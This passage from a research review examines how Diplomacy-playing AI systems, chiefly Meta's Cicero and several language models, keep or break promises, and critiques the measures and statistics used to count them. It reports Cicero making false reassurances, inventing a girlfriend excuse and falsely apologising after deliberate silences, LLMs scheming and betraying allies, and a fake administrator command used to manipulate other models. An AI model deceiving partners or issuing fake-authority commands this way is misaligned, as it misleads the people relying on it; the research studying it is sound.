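The share of contracts kept is also a poor guide to how far a partner can trust the program. Suppose it makes 500 contracts in a game and breaks one, so it keeps 99.8%. If a breach would have helped the program substantially in only two cases, including the one it broke, then it betrayed its partner in half the cases where it had a strong incentive to. A better measure would divide the number of breaches by the number of worthwhile opportunities. The Learned Deviator already estimates the immediate gain from a breach, so researchers could use that estimate to count these opportunities.

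The exact definition also covers less than the word "stab" does, because each contract lasts only one turn. Suppose Russia keeps a peace contract in spring while moving an army to the Austrian border, then declines a new contract in autumn and attacks. Russia has kept every agreement, but an Austrian player who was relying on peace would feel betrayed. An expert would probably start worrying in spring, when the army moved.

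Punishment may not make programs keep their agreements indefinitely either. Bachrach and Kramár (2022) point out in *AI for the board game Diplomacy* that sanctions also harm the player who imposes them, so programs that continue to learn may stop punishing, and cooperation could gradually decline. They suggest that players may need to meet over several games or keep track of each other's reputations.

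### Newer counts for language models

Researchers have since built similar measures for language models. In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's supports for other powers' attacks succeeded, with and without negotiation. In games with four models, the model under test played Russia and the others ran two powers each. When the models could negotiate, DeepSeek-R1's success rate rose from zero to 67% and GPT-4o's from 25% to 40%, while o1's stayed at zero.

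Each of these figures comes from a single game, so a rate of 67% could reflect just two successes in three attempts, and a model that never tried to help anyone could score zero. The measure also leaves out support-holds, which are among the most common friendly signals in no-press play. Newer models have long since replaced all of those tested, so the results are more useful as an example of the method than as a guide to what language models can do.

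*DSGBench (2025)*, a collection of strategy games that includes Diplomacy, measures the share of the game a player spends in alliances. This rewards staying in an alliance even after the partner has stopped being useful.

Two measures from 2026 come from other games and negotiations but would suit Diplomacy. *Cooperate to Compete (2026)* uses a game of conquest and counts how many of a player's negotiations end in a deal and how many promises of support the player makes and receives per deal. A player who receives two promises for each one it makes is either a good bargainer or a poor ally. It's impossible to tell which from the ratio, because these figures count only what players agreed to, not what they did afterwards.

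*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough (2026)* scores a participant in group negotiations by the average share of the others who accept its proposals. A proposal that fails with three of four votes therefore counts for more than one that fails with a single vote. The paper warns that a low score may reflect a real conflict of interests rather than obstruction, and the same applies to Diplomacy neighbours who need the same supply centre. A participant who never makes a proposal gets 0.5, the same as one whose proposals are accepted by half the others on average. A Diplomacy player waiting until 1902 to choose an ally would therefore get the same neutral score as one who never intends to choose.

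All these counts are easiest when agreements have a fixed form. When players write free-form messages, researchers must first work out which orders the players promised. *More Victories, Less Cooperation (2024)* extracted moves from the messages and compared them with the final orders.

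## Cicero's messages compared with its orders

Players in full-press Diplomacy write down their commitments, so a judge can compare their messages with their orders. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for Cicero, Meta's program for the full game. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), call it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Critics who read its games found broken promises and outright falsehoods. Both descriptions are partly right, because Cicero is designed to base each message on its plan at that moment but can change the plan afterwards.

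### How Cicero plans its orders and writes about them

A planner chooses Cicero's orders, and a language model writes its messages. The planner gives the language model an "intent", a set of orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. If the intent has Cicero's army entering Bulgaria with the other player's support, the language model might ask for that support.

The language model learned from nearly 13 million messages that people had exchanged in about 40,000 online games. To teach it to write in line with an intent, the developers had to label every message with one. The orders that players went on to give didn't always match their messages, since some players had lied and others had changed their minds, so the developers trained another model to predict orders from conversations and used its predictions as labels. They left out of its training the 5% of turns that looked most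 like lies, meaning those after which somebody was most likely to complain about a lie on the next turn. In a test on 194 messages, the predictions contained the implied orders 97% of the time.

If a player wrote "I won't attack Belgium" and then attacked it, the label would probably still show no attack. The language model would therefore learn to write those words when the plan is to leave Belgium alone.

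During a game, the planner predicts what the other players will do from the board and from Cicero's conversations with them, using a method much like the one behind Diplodocus. It then chooses the orders $a$ that maximise

$$u(a) + 0.003 \log \tau(a)$$

Here $u(a)$ is Cicero's expected score, and $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a human who had held the same conversations would give those orders.

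The second term gives Cicero a small incentive to keep its word. Suppose it has promised to support Russia, and people who make such a promise give the support 90% of the time and attack Russia 1% of the time. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 4.5, so keeping the promise is worth 0.003 × 4.5, or about 1.4 percentage points of the final score, and Cicero would still attack if that gained it two points.

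The planner also doesn't account for some of the disadvantages of breaking a promise. The network that estimates the value of a position uses the board but not the messages, so a position gets the same value whether or not Cicero misled someone to reach it. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero doesn't model how its messages affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

The language model's drafts then go through filters. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and in games against people they rejected 53% of drafts. Another filter drops a draft if sending it would make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. In a test with only 20 drafts that contradicted the plan, it caught 65% of them. A third filter estimates how the recipient would react and drops drafts that would hurt Cicero, such as those that reveal an attack to its victim.

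### How a sincere promise gets broken

Cicero makes a new plan every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest one. Suppose it is playing Austria and plans to use its army in Budapest to support a Russian fleet from Sevastopol into Rumania. It tells Russia this, but then Turkey offers to support the Budapest army into Rumania instead. Cicero replans, calculates that this gains more, and takes Rumania for itself. Its message to Russia was sincere when sent, but Russia doesn't get the support it was counting on, and nothing in the design makes Cicero tell Russia about the change.

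Replanning also protects Cicero, because a program that stuck to its first offer however the other player replied would be easy to exploit. In an example from the developers' paper, Cicero plays France and suggests to England that they stop fighting. If England agrees, Cicero withdraws its fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England answers that it can't trust Cicero, Cicero attacks Edinburgh. If England demands that Cicero also leave Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies where they are.

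Cicero's promises about later turns are based less on its planning than its promises about the current turn. The planner only works out orders for the current turn, and a model that imitates people supplies the later ones. When Cicero offers to help against Turkey next year, or agrees to keep a border demilitarised for several years, the promise is based only on what a human would probably plan in its position.

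To let Cicero keep up with the pace of the games, the developers ran a separate machine for each conversation and another for Cicero's orders. A message from Germany interrupted only the conversation with Germany, so Cicero could still send England a message based on a plan it had just dropped.

### League results and expert ratings

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. Players had five minutes per turn to negotiate, and games ended after the in-game year 1908. Cicero averaged 25.8% under sum-of-squares scoring, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. No player said during a game that they suspected Cicero was an AI, but one did afterwards.

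Two expert players rated unfiltered messages from Cicero's language model and two simpler versions of it in 126 situations from human games. They judged whether each message fitted the board, whether it fitted the plan, and whether it was notably better than an average human's.

| Version | Fits the board | Fits the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the messages | 62% | 76% | 21% |
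| Also sees the board and past orders | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Also receives intents (Cicero) | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Intents clearly helped, although nine of the 126 messages still didn't fit the plan. Both experts were co-authors of the paper and chose the situations themselves because they found them interesting. They knew a program had written every message, but not which version of the program. They didn't rate any human messages the same way, so it is hard to say how good 37% is.

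These ratings compare Cicero's messages with its plan at the time it wrote them. They don't measure how often its final orders matched what it had told people, which is what a partner cares about most.

The paper reports how often one power supported a move that the other power had actually ordered. This happened 2.6 times between Cicero and another power in an average league game, compared with 3.5 times for human players. When the developers instead used the orders that Cicero would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had written to it, the figure was 2.1. Talking therefore closed about a third of the gap between Cicero's initial plans and human coordination.

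### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

In December 2022, the team answered questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official. They said that Cicero doesn't always follow through on what it has discussed, because its plans may change, but that it "does not intentionally lie" to mislead opponents. Mike Lewis, one of the developers, also wrote that Cicero would never intentionally backstab anyone.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, rejected this after reading the game records. Their main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France:

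1. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea.
2. It told England that it would help if anyone invaded the North Sea.
3. It reported to Germany that England believed this and that they were ready to attack.

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarised zone and soon proposed a joint attack on England to Germany. In another game, as Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to stab it. When a player asked where it had been during a ten-minute outage, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

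A change of plan could explain the demilitarised zone and the attack on Russia. Park and colleagues argue that it can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had already planned the betrayal when it reassured England. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers the developers' best defence, which is that Cicero could, strictly speaking, have changed its plan before each message and changed it back afterwards. The post calls this an absurd way to think about deception, since people expect an intention to last longer than a few seconds.

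Cicero's design suggests two explanations that don't require a plan to fool England. Its filter for contradictions missed about a third of them in testing, so it could have missed a false reassurance. Or Cicero may have been working from a different plan when it wrote to England than when it wrote to Germany. If the developers kept a record of the intent behind each message, anyone with access could check whether Cicero planned to help England when it said it would.

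The two sides also define deception differently. The developers deny that Cicero intends to mislead. Park and colleagues count as deception any systematic creation of false beliefs to achieve some goal other than the truth, whether or not the system has intentions. A program that regularly lets partners rely on outdated promises could be deceptive in their sense even if each promise matched its plans when it was sent. But a few selected examples, two of them from one game, can't establish how often this happens, and so can't show that it is systematic.

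Cicero's excuse about a girlfriend is a simpler case. An intent contains only orders, so the language model can't use it to determine whether a statement about anything else is true. The developers knew that the model invented personal details and blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", but this excuse got through.

After the survey appeared, Meta told the New York Post that it had trained the models solely to play Diplomacy. That is relevant to whether Cicero is dangerous outside the game, but players still need to know how far to trust it.

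### Silences and excuses

Markus Zijlstra, who helped develop Cicero, noticed that it could mislead people without making a false promise. He told Dharna and colleagues that Cicero was generally honest about its plans. When it planned to betray a player, every message it drafted would have revealed the plan, so its filters rejected the drafts and it stopped writing to that player. It sometimes also stopped writing when an ally turned down its plan and suggested a worse one.

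On the next turn, Cicero would often apologise for not having seen the ally's message in time and say it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra thinks Cicero learned this excuse from people, who often use it after a silence. Players tended to forgive Cicero and keep cooperating, as long as it didn't use the excuse on them repeatedly, and by then it had a better position.

The apology is false whenever Cicero had taken the message into account and gone ahead anyway. Checking messages against planned orders doesn't catch this, because the apology is about the past. A judge who looked only for broken promises would also miss it.

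The supplement to Bakhtin and colleagues' paper describes a milder filter than Zijlstra does. When this filter applied, it dropped the three worst of eight drafts, so it alone wouldn't have left Cicero with nothing to send. The other filters may have removed the remaining five, or the model that decides when to write may not have triggered a message.

In the first two years, Cicero tries to write to every player on every turn. Later, it tries to write to any player whom its initial plan has it supporting or joining in an attack. A partner who hears nothing from Cicero in 1905 therefore has reason to suspect that it has no plan to cooperate, and to guard the border. People in an anonymous league had little chance to learn this pattern. They mostly found out that Cicero wasn't cooperating when the orders appeared, as players did when Diplodocus-Low dropped alliances in no-press games.

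### Turning a promise into an order that can be checked

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to count broken promises. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each, and Cicero played all the other powers. The games took more than 200 hours of players' time and produced 27,665 messages, of which Cicero wrote 20,270. The players came from Diplomacy forums, received at least $70 per game, and had ten minutes to negotiate each turn. They knew they would face an AI and had to guess which opponents were AIs.

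Before negotiating, each person entered the orders they planned to give. They marked every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie. For Cicero, the researchers recorded the planned orders directly.

To compare messages with orders automatically, the researchers used Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which turns a sentence into a diagram of who does what to whom. Annotators drew these diagrams by hand for 8,878 messages, about half of which contained nothing about moves. The researchers then trained a parser, a program that produces the diagrams from text. Training on Diplomacy messages raised its agreement with the annotators from 23 to 67 points out of 100.

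Suppose Germany has a fleet in the Skagerrak and initially plans to move it to the North Sea. England, with a fleet in Norway, suggests that Germany go to Sweden and adds "I will support you there." The parser identifies England as the supporter, Germany as the power receiving support, and Sweden as the destination. The message doesn't say which units are involved, so the map has to supply that. England's promise becomes the order $a$, "fleet Norway supports fleet Skagerrak to Sweden". If $A_{\text{final}}$ is the set of orders that England finally gives, then England has broken its commitment when

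$$a \notin A_{\text{final}}$$

England has persuaded Germany if Germany's final orders include the move England suggested and its initial orders did not. If Germany agrees to the suggestion, that counts as a commitment by Germany.

| Final orders | England | Germany, if it agreed |
|---|---|---|
| England supports the move, and Germany goes to Sweden | Keeps its promise and persuades Germany | Keeps its promise |
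| England's fleet holds, and Germany goes to Sweden | Breaks its promise but persuades Germany | Keeps its promise |
| England supports the move, and Germany attacks Norway | Keeps its promise but fails to persuade Germany | Breaks its promise |

In the last row, England's support is unmatched, but England did what it said it would, which the no-press measures can't establish.

The definition of persuasion is loose enough that England would be credited with persuading Germany to move to Sweden even if Germany did so because of something Russia wrote.

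### Broken promises and suspected lies

The table shows the results by who wrote to whom. The percentages in the middle three columns are shares of each row's messages.

| Sender and receiver | Messages | Detected broken commitments | Marked as lies by the receiver | Marked as lies by the sender | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 1,005 (14.4%) | – | 10.9% |
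| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 162 (7.1%) | 45 (2.0%) | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | – | 273 (5.3%) | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | – | – | 7.0% |

People suspected Cicero twice as often as each other, although it broke fewer commitments per message than they did. They also lied to Cicero between two and three times as often as to each other, relative to the number of messages each kind of receiver got. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* gives the rates of deliberate lies as 3.7% to Cicero and 0.6% to humans, but it divides both counts by all the messages that humans sent, which overstates the difference.

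Cicero looks less exceptional when broken commitments are counted per game. It wrote about 205 messages each time it played a power, whereas a human wrote about 107. Cicero broke 130 commitments, or 1.3 per power per game, and the humans broke 98, or 1.4 per power per game. Extra friendly messages that promise nothing lower the rate per message without making Cicero more reliable. A better comparison would divide broken commitments by commitments made, or by the number of times a player would have gained from breaking one, as with the formal contracts of Kramár and colleagues.

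The detector also makes many mistakes. Experts checked 4,792 messages and considered 28 deceptive. The detector flagged 39 messages, including 20 of those 28. In one false alarm, Italy promised to retreat from Serbia to Budapest if it lost Serbia, but the parser recorded this as a promise to move to Serbia.

Such errors matter for the comparison if they affect one side more. The parser sometimes invented a move when a player answered "Sure". If people gave more of these short answers than Cicero, the detector would have wrongly flagged their messages more often. Suppose 70% of its flags were correct for Cicero's messages to humans but only 35% for messages between humans. Cicero and the humans would then have broken commitments at about the same rate, in roughly 0.5% of messages. The researchers report only one overall accuracy figure, so this remains possible.

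The detector looks back only one message and checks only specific moves, so it also misses cases where a player agrees to an alliance without meaning it, which people often do. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) instead uses Cicero's estimates of how good a position is to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive. This could help where no single order contradicts a message, but a proposal that would benefit a liar can still be sincere.

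*Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024) quotes Jonathan May, a co-author of the 24-game study, as saying that what Cicero writes over a game is "garbage" and doesn't reflect what it is doing. The study found few contradictions between Cicero's orders and its messages about specific moves, but May may be right about the vaguer messages, which the detector ignores.

### Why people suspected Cicero

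Players were poor at spotting lies. They marked 162 messages from other humans as lies, and only five of these were among the 45 that the sender had marked as lies. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three.

The human players may have distrusted Cicero partly because they knew it was an AI. After each game they guessed which opponents were AIs, and their average F-score was 0.81. (An F-score combines the share of AIs a player found with the share of the player's accusations that were right, and 1 is perfect.) The researchers take this as evidence that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know it might be there. But about four of each person's six opponents were Cicero, so a player who guessed that all six were AIs would have scored about 0.8.

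Cicero's writing could also have made people suspicious. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that human players communicated transparently and only 17% said the same of the AIs. Contradictory messages, sudden silences and changed plans would all make a player seem less transparent. Researchers could separate the effect of the writing from the effect of believing the sender is an AI by telling players that some human-written messages came from an AI and checking whether players marked more of those messages as lies.

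Like Cicero, the people it played sometimes broke promises after changing their plans. In a sample of 1,611 human messages, experts considered 16 deceptive, but the senders had marked only three of those as lies. France, for example, agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved there. Unless the players marked their messages carelessly, most of these promises were sincere when they made them, which supports the developers' view that a broken promise need not have been a lie.

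### Does Cicero win by strategy or by building alliances?

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* concludes that Cicero relies on strategy and has not mastered persuasion or alliance-building. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it played 99 of the 168 powers, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. The human players also faced several copies of Cicero, which may cooperate more easily with each other than with humans. The league, where one Cicero played six people, is better evidence of its strength.

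Cicero's low success rate at persuasion fits the conclusion, but the measure puts it at a disadvantage. Its planner selects suggestions from orders that the other player is already fairly likely to give. If the player had entered the suggested order before negotiating, following the suggestion doesn't count as persuasion. Good allies often want the same thing, but a player earns no credit on this measure for recognizing that.

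The researchers also ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers, but only three of the seven copies could send messages. Those messages were either ordinary, limited to game actions, or taken at random from old human games. Replacing random messages with the most useful kind gained a power only 0.2 centres on average (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

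This suggests that Cicero gains little from exchanging messages with copies of itself. Bakhtin and colleagues found a larger effect in a similar experiment. They put one Cicero that wrote no messages and ignored those it received among six normal ones. It scored 10.5% (with a standard error of one point), against the 14.3% that a normal one would average. The effect may have been larger because being the only silent player is worse than being one of four.

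Neither experiment involves people, who can take a liking to a partner or hold a grudge. Models that imitate people are a poor substitute. Against six such models, Cicero's score rose from 32% to 50% when it sent about four times as many messages, and removing its intents did not lower its score. The developers explain that in human games, players who write to each other a lot tend to be friendly, so the models treat an opponent who sends many messages as friendly.

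The matched supports in the league suggest a modest benefit from talking to real people. But Diplodocus-High scored about as well against humans in no-press games, where players can't exchange messages, as Cicero did in the league. The opponents and rules were different, but a strong planner can evidently do well without messages. Planning probably accounts for most of Cicero's success in the games it won, but the claim that its alliances contribute little is much less certain.

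A direct test would have Cicero play people with its messages restricted to game actions. The researchers planned five to ten such games. If scores vary from game to game as much as they did for Diplodocus, ten games would give a standard error of about nine points, so the test could detect only a very large drop in Cicero's scores.

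## Language models as Diplomacy players and as judges

Cicero needed a planner and training on millions of human Diplomacy messages. General-purpose language models can play the full game without either. Researchers also use them as judges that read players' messages and count broken promises. A model can read far more games than the three experts of 2022 could, but it is less clear whether its verdicts are right.

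### One model plays France against six copies of another

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) built software that lets almost any language model play full-press Diplomacy. It describes the board in words, including the nearest enemy units and recent orders. Each turn has three rounds of messages, private or public. The model then writes itself a summary of its agreements and whether it intends to keep them, and gives its orders.

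In the main benchmark, the tested model plays France in 20 games that end after 1925 at the latest. Six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model, play the other powers. France's score is

$$\text{score} = Y_{\text{alive}} + SC + \mathbf{1}_{\text{winner}}\,(Y_{\max} - Y_{\text{win}})$$

Here $Y_{\text{alive}}$ is the year France was eliminated or, if it survived, the final year. $SC$ is its number of centres at that point, and the last term gives a winner one point for every year left. The published scores only make sense if years are counted from 1900. France then gets 25 + 16 = 41 points if it survives to 1925 with 16 centres, and 25 + 18 + 5 = 48 if it wins in 1920.

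OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 points, ahead of Moonshot's Kimi-K2 with 40.6, and the weakest model scored 29.4. Both leaders' margins of error exceeded three points, so their order means little. All these models were released in 2025 or earlier and are long out of date. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes newer models carrying out secret schemes together in Blood on the Clocktower, a game of hidden teams.

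The prompt also strongly affects how a model plays. Every model in the benchmark had instructions to "expand aggressively" and avoid passive holds. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried stronger wording, ending with the claim that holds have a "0% win rate". Holds fell from 59% to 24% of the orders given by Mistral-Small, another small model, while moves rose to 66%, leaving only about 10% for supports and convoys. With the same aggressive prompt, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three. A model that looks like a poor ally under one prompt may therefore just be following instructions.

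### What relationship ratings measure

After each round of negotiation, each player rates its relationship with every other power as Enemy (−2), Unfriendly (−1), Neutral (0), Friendly (1) or Ally (2). Duffy and colleagues use the ratings a model receives as a measure of its diplomatic skill.

Large powers receive worse ratings, so models are compared at the same size. If the other players give a model an average rating of −0.2 when it has ten units, and the average for all models with ten units is −0.6, the model scores +0.4 for that size. A model's final score is its average over all sizes. o3 scored much higher than Kimi-K2.

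In the benchmark, however, all the ratings come from copies of Devstral-Small, so they reflect only one small model's judgement of its neighbour. A player could earn a good rating either by being a good ally or by lying well. Every's *AI Diplomacy*, a June 2025 article and website that introduced an early version of the project, describes o3 as scheming against and manipulating other models. If that was typical of o3, its good ratings may partly reflect successful deception.

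Another experiment shows how easily a rating can change. The researchers set up a position in 1920 in which every power considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve its relationships by a given method. Mistral-Small played the other six powers. Lies moved a power away from "Enemy" in 11% of attempts, and a fake administrator's command to obey Turkey and call it "my liege" did so in 31%. That command presumably wouldn't persuade an experienced human player.

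Two powers' ratings of each other need not match. About 40% of the time, Llama 4 Maverick rated another power more warmly than that power rated it. Kimi-K2's ratings matched the other power's 60–70% of the time, among the highest rates. But it also broke the largest share of its promises, so two powers can rate each other as friends just before one betrays the other.

### How a language model counts broken promises

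Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to measure what they call diplomatic reliability. They gave it the messages from eight games for each model they tested. One copy of GPT-4o looked for promises by France and sorted them into four types. If it found several possible promises, the researchers used the one it was most confident about. A second copy compared that promise with France's next orders and decided whether France had kept it.

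The researchers did this for four models, not including o3. The table gives the share of promises that GPT-4o judged broken. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures. The second-to-last column covers all of a model's promises, and the last shows what the overall share would be if each model had made the same mix of promises as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model | Non-aggression | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support | All promises | With Gemini's mix |
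|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 34% | 34% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | 44% | 45% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | 46% | 48% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51% | 48% |

Kimi-K2 broke the most promises overall, partly because nearly half of its promises were for joint attacks, which every model broke often. If both models had made the same mix of promises, Kimi-K2 would have been at least as reliable as Mistral-Small. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most reliable with or without this adjustment.

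The researchers think the models understand how much a promise would restrict them, so they offer neutrality, which is easy to keep, and break promises that are more restrictive. A simpler explanation is that some promises are easier to keep by accident. If France promises to stay out of a war between Austria and Russia, it usually keeps its word by doing nothing. If it promises to support an Italian army into Munich, it has to choose the right unit, name the right destination and write the order correctly. If France forgot its promises and ordered its units at random, it would still keep most promises of neutrality and break nearly all promises of support.

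The instructions make support harder still. In the prompts, reproduced in an appendix to the earlier preprint (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), a model choosing its orders gets a list of possible supports for its own units but has to work out supports for other powers' units by itself. Between 6% and 14% of the tested models' orders were invalid. Some of the broken support promises may therefore be clerical errors rather than treachery, though they still make the model a bad partner.

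The judge's prompt also defines promises broadly, including suggestions that begin with "Let's" or "We should". If France writes "Let's attack Germany", Italy declines, and France then doesn't attack, the judge can still count a broken promise by France. An experienced player would hardly call that a betrayal. These rates can't be compared with Cicero's 0.8%, which was a share of all its messages and covered only promises about specific moves.

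### Nobody compared the promise counts with human judgments

Duffy and colleagues tested their method on 50 messages by running GPT-4o at three temperatures, settings that control how random its answers are. The three versions agreed on 84% of their answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

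An observed agreement of 84% and a kappa of 0.5 imply a chance agreement of 68%, which is how often two judges would agree if each said yes to a random 80% of messages. The three versions' agreement was therefore only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

This shows only that GPT-4o is moderately consistent with itself, though the researchers regard it as validating their approach. If the model misreads a support order, all three versions will probably misread it the same way. The researchers report neither a comparison with human judgments nor a separate test of how well the second copy decided whether orders kept a promise.

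Experienced players could check a sample of GPT-4o's judgments with fairly little effort. For example, if GPT-4o classified 40% of promises as broken, players could examine 100 of these and 100 of the others. If they confirmed 70 of the first group and found ten broken promises in the second, the corrected rate would be 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10% = 34%. Doing this separately for support promises would also show how many failures came from badly written orders.

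### A promise kept for one turn, and an invasion later

The judge checks only the next set of orders, so it can also miss betrayals that a human reader would notice at once. The preprint describes a game in which Kimi-K2 played France and Devstral-Small played Italy. In autumn 1906, France demanded that Italy withdraw two armies. In return, it offered to move its army from Piedmont to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps.

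According to Duffy and colleagues, Italy complied fully. France still invaded in spring 1908, using the army in Tuscany against Rome. France's private diary described that army as well placed to threaten Italy.

France kept the most specific part of its promise by moving to Tuscany in 1906. The invasion would not count against France unless it made a new promise in 1908. A strong human playing Italy would have objected in 1906, because Tuscany borders both Rome and Venice.

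The researchers contrast this with a game in which Kimi-K2 played Turkey and the stronger o3 played Russia. Russia demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, and Turkey surrendered the city, although it could still have defended itself. Russia then attacked Ankara, and by autumn 1905 Turkey had no centres left. In its last messages, Turkey even told the player that had destroyed it about Italy's plans.

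The researchers think this suggests that Kimi-K2 bullies weak models and submits to strong ones. But Kimi-K2 was winning in the first game and in trouble in the second, so its position may explain the difference as well as the opponent does. Replaying the Turkish position with Devstral-Small as Russia would help separate the effect of the position from that of the opponent.

### Did good relations hold o3 back?

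o3 and Kimi-K2 had almost the same score in the benchmark, although o3 had much better relationships. Duffy and colleagues wondered whether those relationships made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. They ran the benchmark again without messages. If they were right, o3 should have pulled ahead once it had no agreements to respect.

| Version of the game | o3's lead over Kimi-K2 | p-value |
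|---|---|---|
| With messages | 0.65 points | 0.79 |
| Without messages | 3.1 points | 0.021 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good. o3's lead without messages is therefore unlikely to be luck, but its lead with messages could easily be.

This still doesn't show that messages reduced the lead. For that, the difference between the two leads, 2.45 points, would have to be too large to be chance. The p-values imply standard errors of about 1.3 points for the lead without messages and 2.4 for the lead with them, so the standard error of the difference is

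$$\sqrt{1.3^2 + 2.4^2} \approx 2.7$$

The difference of 2.45 points is smaller than its standard error. If messages had no effect on the lead, a difference this large would turn up more than a third of the time. For a difference of this size to reach two standard errors, each model would have to play about 100 games in each version instead of 20. At the prices in the paper, o3's games with messages would then cost about $1,250.

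Even a real difference could have other explanations. Kimi-K2 may gain more from messages than o3 does. Its threats worked on Devstral-Small in the Italian game, and it can't make threats in no-press play.

The ratings also do not clearly support the idea that o3 was reluctant to attack its allies. o3 did well in the other powers' ratings of it, but any reluctance to attack them should depend on its ratings of them. The paper reports that every model except Claude Opus 4 rated the other powers much lower as it gained centres. By the time o3 was strong enough to choose between its allies' centres, it may no longer have considered them allies.

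The game records would allow a more direct test. Researchers could find the turns on which o3 could have taken a centre from a power it rated as Friendly or Ally, count how often it did so, and compare that rate with its rate for similar opportunities against powers it rated as Neutral. If o3 took centres less often from Friendly or Ally powers, the benchmark would have penalized it for the kind of restraint that Expert 2 praised in Diplodocus-High.

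### Labelling how players negotiate

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, asked a language model an easier question. Their judge doesn't look for promises or compare messages with orders. It only decides which of eight tactics a message contains:

- discussing moves and plans
- sharing information about other players
- giving reasons
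- building rapport
- apologising
- expressing personal thoughts
- paying compliments
- reassuring the other player about their position

Unlike Duffy and colleagues, these researchers compared the judge with people. Three of them labelled 128 messages from human games. The paper calls the three experts, but they applied written instructions for the labels, so their expertise differs from that of the strong players in the 2022 review. The researchers then tested three small language models with four prompts each. Qwen3-8B did best when it received both the instructions and examples.

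The researchers measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The three people's agreement with each other averaged 0.678. The language models agreed moderately well with them on average, and better than crowd workers had. Agreement was high for apologies and compliments, around 0.8 for reassurance and only around 0.6 for personal thoughts. Since they chose the best of 12 combinations on the same 128 messages, Qwen3-8B would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

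Li and colleagues preferred AC1 to the usual kappa because some tactics are rare, and kappa can then be low even though the judges agree on nearly every message. For two judges and a yes-or-no label, AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement as

$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the average share of messages that the two judges label yes.

AC1 has the opposite weakness. In the table, a person finds apologies in four of 100 messages, and two imaginary judges label the same messages.

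| Judge | Apologies found, out of 4 | False alarms | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds half of them | 2 | 2 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Always answers no | 0 | 0 | 96% | 0 | 0.96 |

Apologies and compliments are rare in these messages, so a judge that never found any would still get an excellent AC1. The high agreement on them is therefore weak evidence of how many Qwen3-8B finds. Knowing what share of the human-labelled apologies it caught would help.

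### Tactics and centres gained

Qwen3-8B then labelled the messages in 4,000 human games from webDiplomacy. All eight tactics correlated positively with gaining centres in the same year, from 0.13 for personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in centres gained. Models that predicted success from the tactics were correct about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

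Players who write more use more of every tactic, so the researchers also ran a regression that controlled for message length. Discussing moves and building rapport still had positive coefficients, while reassurance, sharing information and personal thoughts had negative ones. These signs call for some caution because the regression also lets each tactic's effect vary with length, so each coefficient may describe the effect only when message length is zero.

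Winners used more of the tactics than losers with the same number of centres, most clearly at five and six centres. That makes it less likely that winners wrote more only because they were already ahead. It doesn't show that the tactics helped them win, since players with a promising joint attack also have more to discuss.

Apologising had a correlation of 0.18 with gaining centres. This might be because apologies repair alliances, or because players apologise after taking a centre from an ally. Comparing apologies made before a gain with those made after it would help to distinguish between these explanations.

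### How language models' messages differ from people's

For the comparison with people, Li and colleagues took 1,000 negotiations from human games and had three models write a reply to a player's last message. They counted each tactic per sentence, averaged the counts into a profile of eight numbers for each model, and measured its distance from the human profile. One of their measures was the cosine distance,

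$$1 - \frac{\mathbf{m} \cdot \mathbf{h}}{\|\mathbf{m}\|\,\|\mathbf{h}\|}$$

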